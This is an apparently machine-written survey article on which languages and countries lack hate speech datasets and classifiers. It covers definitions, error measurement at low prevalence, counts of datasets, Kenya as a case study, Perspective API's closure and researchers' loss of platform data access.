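# Languages and countries without hate speech detection tools

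## What a hate speech classifier is and when a language or country lacks one

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores or labels the text of a post by whether it attacks people because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. Social media companies run classifiers on new posts to pick out the ones to remove or send to human reviewers. Researchers use them to estimate how much hate circulates and whom it targets. Most classifiers learn from hand-labelled examples, most of which are in English. For the great majority of the world's 7,000 or so languages, nobody has published a labelled dataset or a classifier, which leaves a coverage gap. Some countries where people post in English also have a coverage gap, because they have no classifier for the way English is written there.

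### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. It leaves out remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith, so it covers an insult to a president's ethnic group but not the same insult to the president. The definition has no legal force, and international human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech.

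For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had native speakers label a random sample of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. They give "Venezuelans are useless" as a hateful tweet, a mild example that counts as hateful because it attacks people for their national origin. Their example of offensive language is "Stop spewing rubbish, fool". Offensive language means insults or profanity that do not attack anyone for a protected characteristic.

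*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 published definitions into 14 elements and uses them to distinguish hate speech from offensive language. Offensive language combines a message, a target and malevolent content. It becomes hate speech when it attacks a characteristic that the target's group shares. On this account, all hate speech is offensive, but most offensive language is not hate speech. Annotators usually have to choose one label per post, so "offensive" in a dataset means offensive but not hateful.

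Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech. Its best-known source is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. "Nobody asked you, go and bore some other forum" would fit, though it contains no swear word and mentions no group. Jigsaw's annotators could mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness or its likely effect alone, so the scores follow a looser rule than the published definition. Some researchers who study hate speech with this service use its separate score for attacks on identity. Others use the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something broader.

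Definitions of hate speech differ most on whether they include attacks on political groups. HateDay includes them, with "Greens are vermin" as an example, and on that basis 1.0% of German tweets were hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled the same day of Twitter again but followed the platform's own policy, which does not protect political affiliation, and found 0.25% for German. Political hate made up 66% of the German hate in HateDay, and without it the earlier figure would fall to about 0.34%, so the definition accounts for most of the drop. The rest probably reflects other differences, such as the newer study's larger sample and extra round of checking. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels would label a large share of hateful German posts differently, even if both worked as intended.

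### Building a classifier

Building a classifier starts with collecting posts. A random sample reflects real traffic but contains very little hate. In random samples of 30,000 tweets per language, Tonneau and colleagues found 58 hateful tweets in English and 32 in Portuguese. At the English rate, a team would have to label about half a million tweets to get 1,000 hateful examples. Most builders therefore search for slurs, or look at topics and accounts where they expect hate. This gives them enough examples for training, but the dataset has a much higher share of hate than real traffic does, and it contains mainly the kinds they thought to look for.

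Software then sorts the posts by language. Twitter attached a language label to every tweet, and researchers have generally relied on it. The label may be wrong or missing for an under-resourced language, meaning one with little digital text and weak language software. A post that mixes two languages (code-mixing) does not fit under one label. Sorting by country is even harder. The 2026 Twitter study used the location that people enter in their profiles, which identified a country for only about a quarter of users.

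Next, speakers of the language label the posts. The HateDay team recruited 36 annotators, three for each of eight languages and four countries, and gave them long written guidelines. Each annotator practised on batches of 100 posts until agreement within the group reached a set level. Three people then labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. For the 2026 study, the researchers inserted four known examples of hate or other violations into every batch of 2,500 tweets, and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one.

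Even with this much care, annotators disagree, so no classifier can match their labels perfectly. All three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of the HateDay tweets, but that figure overstates their reliability, since most tweets are plainly neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when annotators do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the 2026 data it was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

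Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained multilingual model, which has already learned patterns of vocabulary and grammar from large amounts of unlabelled text in many languages. During fine-tuning, the model scores a labelled post, and the training program compares that score with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of posts. Pretraining can make a fairly small labelled dataset enough, but it helps less when the original text contained little of the language.

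The finished classifier returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which a post counts as flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked their thresholds ad hoc and did not report them. The score is not the probability that a post is hateful. Jigsaw, for example, scaled Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic, a proportion unlike that of any real website. With a general-purpose language model, there may be no threshold to choose. When the 2026 Twitter study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the prompt included a definition of hate speech and instructions to label each tweet 1 or 0, so the model gave no score.

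Finally, the builders test the classifier on labelled posts that they did not use in training. These posts usually come from their own dataset, which has a larger share of hate than real traffic does. Largely because of this difference, such test sets overstate how well classifiers do on real traffic.

### Measuring errors when hate is rare

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two:

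F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, weighted equally regardless of how many posts each class contains.

Precision, recall, F1 and macro F1 all depend on the threshold, but average precision does not. It is the mean of the precision values at each hateful post when all posts are ranked from highest to lowest score. If two of ten posts are hateful and they rank first and fourth, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful posts in the data, so the baseline is about 0.003 when 0.3% of posts are hateful.

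Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of posts are hateful. At about that rate, 1,000,000 posts would include 3,000 hateful ones. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 2,400 hateful posts and 49,850 harmless ones. On a test set of 2,000 posts, half of them hateful, the same classifier would flag 800 hateful posts and 50 harmless ones.

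| | Real traffic | Half-hateful test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 997,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 2,400 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 49,850 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 4.6% | 94.1% |
| Macro F1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. It scores very well on the test set, but on real traffic about 19 of every 20 flags are wrong. A moderator who checks 100 posts an hour, the pace assumed in the 2026 study, would need about 520 hours to find the 2,400 hateful posts among those flagged. This problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of correct decisions. Accuracy is 95% on real traffic, higher than on the test set, and a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.7%. That program would also have a macro F1 of about 0.50, so the 0.53 in the table is a poor result.

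In general, if *p* is the share of hateful posts, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the false alarms in the second part of the denominator far outnumber the correct flags. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.24% of harmless posts, about one in 415, instead of one in 20.

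The formula also makes precision hard to compare between languages. In the 2026 study, 0.60% of French tweets and 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful. A classifier with the recall and false alarm rate above in both languages would have a precision of 8.8% in French and 1.7% in Portuguese. Low precision in a language can therefore mean that the classifier handles the language badly, that hate is rarer in it, or both.

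### Five meanings of "no available model"

Saying that a language has no model can mean five things: there is no dataset, no downloadable classifier, no commercial service, no known private model at a platform, or no general-purpose language model that works adequately in that language.

The most basic thing a language can lack is a dataset of labelled posts, which is needed both to train a classifier in the ordinary way and to check one that comes from elsewhere. Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, had no such dataset until recently. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), the first open annotated corpus of code-mixed Wolof tweets dates from 2025 and contains 3,510 tweets. A dataset may also exist but be unavailable. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried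 to gather hate speech datasets in eight languages but could not obtain half of the Indonesian ones they had identified.

A country can have labelled posts but no classifier that outsiders can download. For Kenya, the HateDay team found datasets that they could combine into a test set, but no open-source model on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. They searched in August 2024, and the 2026 study, which uses the same search, still lists none for Kenya. Turkish and Indonesian each had one. A language may also have a classifier only for a related task. The Senegalese review describes a 2025 model for mixed Wolof and French that detects abusive messages, a wider category than hate speech.

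Commercial services can partly fill both gaps. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages for Perspective, including Arabic, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Turkish, Bengali, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic are not on the list. The HateDay researchers still received scores when they submitted Turkish tweets, so getting a score doesn't prove that a tool supports the language. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers users no help in moving to another tool. Microsoft sells a content safety service with a category for hate, which it has trained and tested in eight languages, all European or East Asian. The service accepts other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary.

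Platforms have their own models, which they seldom let outsiders examine. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) puts the company's previous coverage at around 80 languages and states that newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online. Most languages have few speakers, so the newer systems could still leave out thousands of them. Meta does not name the languages covered, and the accompanying announcement, Meta (2026), gives test results for scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation, but not for hate speech. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta has a working hate speech model for a particular small language, and can say only that there is "no known model".

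General-purpose language models accept text in almost any language, but a list of supported languages does not show how well they detect hate speech in each one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses guard models, which are language models adapted for moderation. The makers of one guard model say it covers 17 languages, and the makers of another say 119. The paper reports tests of five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. Some of the sentences were pairs that shared a slur or swear word but used it differently. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones. The more capable systems did better than the weaker ones in nine languages but stayed near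 chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Arabic and Hindi each have hundreds of millions of speakers. Testing a system in this way also requires native speakers to write or label the sentences, so the missing dataset is an obstacle here too.

### Why a country can lack a model when its language has one

English has more datasets and classifiers than any other language, yet Kenya, where English dominates Twitter, had no model of its own. This matters because the meaning of a word depends on where people use it. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation for Pakistani in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. A classifier trained on British posts would tend to flag Pakistanis who are writing about themselves, while one trained on posts from Pakistan would tend to miss British abuse that uses the word. Adding more English data does not solve this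 by itself, since the two sets of labels contradict each other and a short post often doesn't show where it was written. The researchers therefore count coverage by what they call geo-cultural context, the combination of a language and a country.

Hate speech differs between countries in its targets as well as its vocabulary, and a classifier has trouble with targets that were rare in its training data. In the HateDay samples, religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of all hate in the Indian sample and was absent from the Kenyan one, while attacks on caste appeared only in the Indian sample. The Kenyan sample had just 31 hateful tweets, too few to establish that religious hate is absent from Kenyan Twitter, but the difference from India is too large to be due to chance alone.

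Definitions of hate speech also transfer poorly between cultures. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collects 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures and examines one dataset of Levantine Arabic, the variety spoken in Syria, Jordan and neighbouring countries. The dataset's definition comes from an English-language academic source and covers gender and sexual orientation. The legal definitions the paper compares it with do not cover these. Syria's concerns race, and Jordan's stresses physical action and terrorism. The broader definition may well protect people better, but a classifier trained on that dataset applies a standard from outside the region, and a user in Amman has no way of knowing this.

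For a language such as Icelandic, which people speak mainly in one country, covering the language is nearly the same as covering the country. This is far from true in India, where people speak many languages. The 2026 study lists downloadable models for abusive language in Bengali, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil and English as used in India, but these models do little for people there who post in other languages.

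## Counts of datasets and models by language and country

Nobody keeps a full register of hate speech datasets or classifiers. The available counts come from researchers who picked some languages, searched catalogues and the web, and checked what they found. Each count therefore depends on where they looked and what they accepted.

### Datasets in eight large languages

In a 2024 survey, Tonneau and colleagues kept 75 of 143 candidate hate speech datasets in eight languages with a large presence on social media. They took 80 candidates from an online catalogue of hate speech data, 20 more from an earlier survey, and another 43 from the first three pages of Google results for each language. They kept a dataset if it had some documentation, if they could download it or get it from its makers, and if it labelled hate speech in the United Nations' broad sense.

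| Language | Candidates | Could not obtain | Kept | Labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 5 | 29 | 623,272 |
| Arabic | 16 | 0 | 12 | 478,326 |
| German | 10 | 1 | 7 | 120,085 |
| Spanish | 9 | 1 | 7 | 48,861 |
| Turkish | 7 | 0 | 6 | 151,921 |
| French | 8 | 0 | 6 | 25,486 |
| Portuguese | 11 | 3 | 5 | 46,914 |
| Indonesian | 7 | 3 | 3 | 14,904 |

The most common reason for dropping a candidate was that it labelled toxicity or offensive language instead of hate speech. The team dropped 46 English candidates, only five of them because it could not get the data. It dropped four Indonesian candidates, three of them for that reason. The survey reports that half of Indonesian datasets were unobtainable, but this figure counts only those three and the three that the team kept.

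In 2016, every available dataset in these eight languages was in English. By 2023, the cumulative English share had fallen to 39%. A cumulative share can fall even while researchers keep making English datasets. Datasets in the other seven languages appeared later, but their number then grew faster.

The totals make some languages look better served than they are. Six datasets are multilingual, and the survey counts each once for every language it covers, so the 75 entries correspond to 65 separate titles. One of the Arabic datasets on misogyny contains another dataset from the same list. Of the 478,326 labelled Arabic posts, 403,688 (84%) come from one collection of Jordanian tweets. Without it, Arabic would have about 75,000 labelled posts, fewer than Turkish or German.

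A widely used language can also be missing from the catalogue. HateDay covers the same eight languages, which Tonneau and colleagues selected as the most common on Twitter with at least one catalogue entry in August 2024. Japanese was excluded because it had no entry, although it made up 20.9% of original tweets, second only to English. The catalogue may not list every existing dataset, and Japanese has since gained at least one small toxicity dataset, with about 4,900 texts.

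### Countries behind the datasets

Public datasets usually leave out where a post came from, so Tonneau and colleagues had to infer it for their survey of English, Arabic and Spanish datasets. They could get tweet IDs for 9 of 15 English Twitter datasets, 6 of 11 Arabic ones and 4 of 6 Spanish ones. They used the IDs to request each tweet's coordinates and the user's profile location from Twitter. If a tweet had coordinates, they assigned the user to the country where they fell. Otherwise, they used a Google service that matches place names to countries on the profile location. They checked 50 matches per language by hand and found 92% to 96% of them correct. The service tended to miss flag emojis and nicknames such as "Down Under".

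Most of the post authors who could be located were in the United States and the United Kingdom for English, in Jordan for Arabic, and in Chile and Spain for Spanish. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented in the English data; Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic data; and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish data. This was true relative to both the Facebook and Instagram advertising audience in each language and the number of speakers in each country.

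Part of the skew comes from Twitter. The English data's distribution across countries correlated at 0.99 with that of Twitter's English-speaking users, although some countries' shares still differed considerably. The correlation was 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, largely because the makers of some big datasets set out to study one country. The Chilean dataset, for instance, began with a search for Chilean slang. Such datasets are narrow, but users can tell what they cover, whereas makers of English datasets almost never named a country. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets report where both the posts and the annotators came from, and the two at least partly match. No English dataset reports both. In one large English dataset, 48% of the paid annotators were from Venezuela.

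The evidence is weakest for English, where the team could locate the users behind only 8% of all labelled posts, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. The count leaves out deleted tweets and users who give no location, and these may not be spread evenly across countries, so the exact country shares are uncertain. The general skew towards the US and the UK is more credible because Twitter's users are skewed the same way.

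### Surveys and audits since 2024

Later surveys cover more languages but have similar gaps. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) searched for papers using keywords that named about 25 languages, of which only Swahili was from sub-Saharan Africa. Its general keywords, such as "low-resource dataset", could still find work on Hausa or Amharic, but less reliably than a search by name. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) has a table of 18 detection techniques and the languages in which researchers have tried them. All 18 rows include English and none includes a sub-Saharan African language, though the survey discusses African datasets elsewhere.

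Research on language model safety, a newer and wider field that includes hate speech, may be concentrating more on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, with little attention even to large languages such as Chinese. This is compatible with the falling English share of hate speech datasets, because the two reviews count different things, but it suggests that the earlier trend may not carry over to the tools now replacing classifiers.

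Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing systems, are similarly narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 test safety, including hate speech detection, and 10 test general ability. Nine of the 10 ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent.

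Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features. Safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialect and code-mixing, where 18 of the 27 got zero because they test only the standard written language. The two that cover everyday mixed speech most fully both come from Singapore, where people mix English, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects within a sentence. They found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where mixing is just as common.

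The figure of 18 is approximate. When the second author scored 12 of the benchmarks again without seeing the first scores, the two scorers agreed exactly in 51% of cases, and dialect was among the features on which they agreed least. They then tightened the definitions and rescored. The count of seven benchmarks that focus on low-resource languages is more reliable because it depends less on such judgements.

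A benchmark's list of languages may also not show how its makers produced the data for each language. Many benchmarks are written in English and then translated. MultiJail, a test of whether harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. Translated prompts can test whether a system understands a language, but they contain few of the insults its speakers use. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, includes seven local categories of harm that the standard lists lack, among them regional separatism.

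### Kenya

Tonneau and colleagues searched for open-source models in August 2024 and found none made for Kenya, so they tested Perspective API and two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. All three did poorly on Kenyan tweets. The team did not test classifiers trained on English from other countries, which would also have run on these tweets.

Kenya did have data. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited the datasets available in Hausa, Swahili and French, and checked each language's part of a multilingual dataset separately. One of the oldest Kenyan sources they trace is Hate_Speech_Kenya, a corpus from 2019. The main later ones are XTREMESPEECH, with passages labelled by Kenyan fact-checkers; AfriSenti, a sentiment collection; PolitiKweli, on election misinformation; Onyango and colleagues' dataset on political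 hate speech; and the Swahili part of AfriHate, a collection in 15 African languages.

| Dataset | Year | Kenyan or Swahili part | Labels | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREMESPEECH | 2022 | Kenyan passages, about 8% purely Swahili | Derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous | 0.13 |
| AfriSenti | 2023 | 2,401 tweets | Sentiment | None reported |
| PolitiKweli | 2024 | 6,556 tweets, all but 211 code-mixed | True or false claims | None reported |
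| Onyango and colleagues | 2024 | 101,014 tweets | Political hate speech | 0.44, later 0.55 |
| AfriHate | 2025 | 21,092 tweets | Hateful, abusive or neither | 0.55 |

The four rows that give a size add up to about 131,000 tweets, but many tweets are counted more than once. Onyango and colleagues built their set by merging Hate_Speech_Kenya, PolitiKweli and AfriSenti, and the AfriHate team relabelled tweets from the same three sources. If Onyango and colleagues included all three sources in full, the four rows contain at most about 101,000 different tweets. If a classifier is trained on one of these sets and tested on another, some of the test tweets might also be in its training data, which would inflate its score.

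The labels also vary in purpose. AfriSenti has no labels for hate, and its makers deleted offensive content while collecting it, so it is a poor source of hateful posts. PolitiKweli labels false claims. The XTREMESPEECH annotators agreed little more than chance would predict, although the makers had recruited local people so that the labels would fit Kenya. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which were designed for comparing countries, and doubt that Kenyans distinguish "derogatory" from "exclusionary" in the same way. That explanation is reasonable, but a sample of unusually difficult passages would also lower agreement. Differences in agreement of a few hundredths between datasets mean little, because their makers measured it in different ways.

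Several resources have appeared since the 2024 search. HateDay added 20,000 labelled tweets by users in Kenya, but too few of them are hateful to train a classifier. AfriHate followed in 2025. UbuntuGuard, released in 2026, is a set of synthetic conversations in ten African languages, including Swahili, for testing moderation models. A network of government AI institutes has tested AI agents in Swahili, with a contribution from Kenya's institute, but those tests concern fraud and leaks of private information. Onuoha and colleagues point out that someone who hears of these tests might wrongly conclude that Swahili now has a test for hate speech. Their audit covers datasets, so it does not show whether anyone has released a Kenyan classifier since 2024.

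### Perspective API's coverage and closure

Researchers without their own classifier usually relied on the free Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a project's quota on request. By 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment sections of large publishers.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of them, used it to score the output of language models in 61, to measure abuse in online discussions in 50, and to filter training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques. The real number is probably higher, since the team could not get the full text of 57 papers that might have qualified.

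The 18 languages Perspective supported affected which countries researchers could easily study. A researcher comparing abuse in Germany, Brazil and India could send all the posts to Perspective, but could not rely on it for Turkey, Bangladesh or Ethiopia, because it did not support their main languages. In Kenya, it covered English posts but not Swahili ones, so a study based on it would have described only part of the country's online hate.

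Scores were not comparable even between the languages on the list. Earlier research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that the service rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. A researcher who relied on these scores without adjusting them would have overestimated abuse in Germany and underestimated it in India.

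Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ahead of its closure at the end of the year. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a separate tool of this kind as one reason in its closure notice, and says other tools have drawn on Perspective's example.

Results from Perspective were already hard to repeat before this. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so researchers could not request an earlier version. When a team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of English test prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, although the text had not changed. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

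After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore posts with the service. This is worst for studies in which researchers collected their own posts and published only averages, because even a reader with the same posts could no longer check those averages. Any long-running measurement that depended on the service will also end. A team that has tracked abuse in Brazilian politics since 2018, say, would have to switch tools and could not easily tell a real change in abuse from a difference between the tools.

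To save what they could, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and published the scores for 5.9 million texts. Anyone can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive has the same imbalance as the datasets in it, and about a third of it comes from a single collection of English comments. Scoring failed for about 265,000 texts, mostly in languages that Perspective did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Perspective gave no version number, so the team could record only the time of each request. The archive therefore shows how Perspective behaved in mid-2026 and cannot be used to confirm what it returned in 2019.

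The replacements cover less or have the same weakness. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, handles seven languages. Its makers trained it on Jigsaw data, so it also measures toxicity instead of hate speech. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the model's name. Open models that moderate according to a written policy can stay fixed if researchers keep a copy of the model and record the exact wording of the policy.

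### Word lists

Lists of slurs and swear words exist for many more languages than classifiers do. Hatebase, a database that relied on contributions from the public, sorted terms by language and country. Meta released lists for about 200 languages in 2022 together with a translation model, mainly to check whether translations contained insults that the originals did not. A list is easy to make because it requires only speakers who know the words, not labelled posts. Thousands of smaller languages may not have such a list.

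Checking posts against a list of words is nevertheless a poor way to detect hate speech. Das and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling for people of a certain religion to be kept out of a place. It contains no abusive word, so a list would miss it. Lists also flag posts that aren't hateful. Offensive tweets in HateDay outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so a list that included ordinary swear words would mostly flag posts that attack no group. List matching also cannot distinguish someone who uses a slur from someone who reports having been called one.

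A single list of terms also cannot suit every country that shares a language. For example, the Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. Sorting terms by country, as Hatebase did, helps with this problem but not with the others.

Word lists help researchers collect posts for annotation, and many of the datasets in the 2024 survey began with a keyword search. Onuoha and colleagues still left word lists out of their audit because a list contains no sentences or labels, so researchers cannot use it alone to train a classifier or measure its errors.

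### What inventories cannot show

An inventory misses models that platforms don't release, so Twitter may have had models for Kenya even though the 2024 search found none. Platforms can also use information that outsiders lack, such as a user's history and reports from other users.

Counting datasets also reveals little about their quality, and one small, careful dataset can be more useful than several inconsistent ones. In HateDay, the number of labelled posts available for a language or country had no significant correlation with how well the best model performed there, though with only 12 cases the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task in which teams built detectors for four languages. The best score was for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with far fewer resources than English. Its annotators agreed much more often than the English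 ones, and its posts were easier to classify.

Models' lists of supported languages should be read with similar caution. DuoGuard, a moderation model, has claimed support for 29 languages but was tested in four. WildGuard, another moderation model, had an F1 score of 79% on Singaporean English and 2% on Tamil from the same country. It had been tested only in English, so the low Tamil score is unsurprising.

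Finally, an entry may be out of date or may never have been correct. The online page for NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset, lists 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that should hold them does not exist. The paper on TukaBench, a set of test prompts, describes 986 items in Hausa, of which the makers have released 300. Onuoha and colleagues found these gaps by opening the files and counting. A model needs a further check even if it still downloads and runs, because slurs and coded expressions change, and the training data for a classifier built on posts from 2019 does not include the newer ones.

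## What researchers who build these tools say stands in the way

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) asked 22 people who build language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and Quechua (a group of Indigenous languages of the Andes) why so few datasets exist. Quechua has 8 to 10 million speakers, and each of the others has about 80 million or more. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, studied moderation in the same four languages. Both projects cover harmful content in general, including hate speech.

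### The interviews and the CDT studies

Shahid and colleagues recruited people who had worked on detecting harmful content automatically, or who had developed language models and tools in one of the four languages. They approached some directly and found others through referrals. Six participants specialised in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Arabic and three in Quechua. The other two worked for vendors that build moderation tools for Indian languages. Twelve participants were academics, and four came from the safety teams of Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the languages, but half of the participants worked in North America or Europe. Only one of the three Quechua experts was based in Peru.

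Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered data collection, annotation, text preparation and model training. An engineer can describe the step at which a tool failed and what happened next, so interviews like these can establish how a problem arises, but not how common or serious it is. The paper mostly reports what "many" or "some" participants thought, without measuring error rates, and people who recommend each other may hold similar views.

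CDT interviewed users, moderators and company representatives, and held roundtables with language technology researchers. Its series started with Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) and includes Bhatia and Elswah's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), by Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, then compared all four languages. CDT also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, and 58% of the Tamil group and 22% of the Swahili group said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. Some of those decisions may have been correct, so these figures are not error rates. Elswah worked on both projects, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

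### Access to posts

Experts inside companies could easily get posts, but academics could not. One professor in Tanzania wanted to study how hate speech had changed between Kenyan elections. Around the 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" (spots). By 2022 they were using a popular song, "sipangwi" (I am not told what to do). The professor couldn't get the old posts or the recent ones. In 2018 and 2019, Twitter's free service went back only two weeks.

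Twitter later gave academics much better access through its API, which lets programs request data. *AfriHate* (2025) used this access before it closed, when it allowed researchers to collect up to 10 million tweets a month but supported only two African languages. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end within days, according to *Twitter API access fees threaten research* by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. The new prices came on March 29, according to a letter from a coalition of researchers published by Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists them as $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million.

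Those prices make random samples very expensive. At Tonneau and colleagues' average of 0.29% hateful tweets, a team that wanted 1,000 hateful examples would have to buy about 345,000 random tweets, which would require almost three years of the smaller package or a month of the larger one. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues still relies on 375 million tweets from a single day in September 2022. Buying that many tweets now would cost about $1.9 million, at $5,000 per million.

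A survey of 167 researchers found more than 100 projects that had been cancelled, halted or switched to other platforms, according to the Columbia Journalism Review interview *Q&A* (2023). About half of the researchers feared legal trouble if they continued to study Twitter, which had sued a group that documented hate speech on the platform. The survey covered all kinds of Twitter research, so the number of hate speech datasets lost is unknown, but *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) lists the cost of access among its limitations. AfriHate's tweets end in 2023, so it contains none of the expressions that came into use later.

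Other platforms have also restricted access. Reddit limited its free API, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants complained that TikTok offered its research API only in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee told Shahid and colleagues that companies had become cautious about sharing data after ChatGPT came out, because they were competing to build their own language models. Mimizuka and colleagues give the same reason.

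The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. Researchers anywhere can apply, but they must be studying systemic risks to the EU, which would be hard to argue for a study of abuse in Quechua. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey about this access. Most respondents who had applied had been refused or had not heard back. The team then interviewed 19 researchers, but none were based in Africa or Asia, where access may well be worse.

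Some of the 22 experts stopped studying online harm in their regions. Others collected posts by hand, ran community surveys or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages. These methods were slow and produced small, inconsistent datasets, often too small to train a model.

### Sorting and labelling posts

Researchers who do get posts have to find the ones in their language. Participants said that scraping tools often labelled posts as English when they mixed languages or used Latin letters for the participants' language. Tamil researchers found that language detection software confused Tamil-English posts with Kannada-English or Telugu-English ones, because the three Indian languages are related, so they spent part of their annotation budget checking the language of each post. For Maghrebi researchers, the software often failed to separate Arabic from Farsi and Urdu, which use similar scripts.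 Companies have the same problem. One industry employee said that moderators in Kenya had to label Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because the software could not direct posts to the right people.

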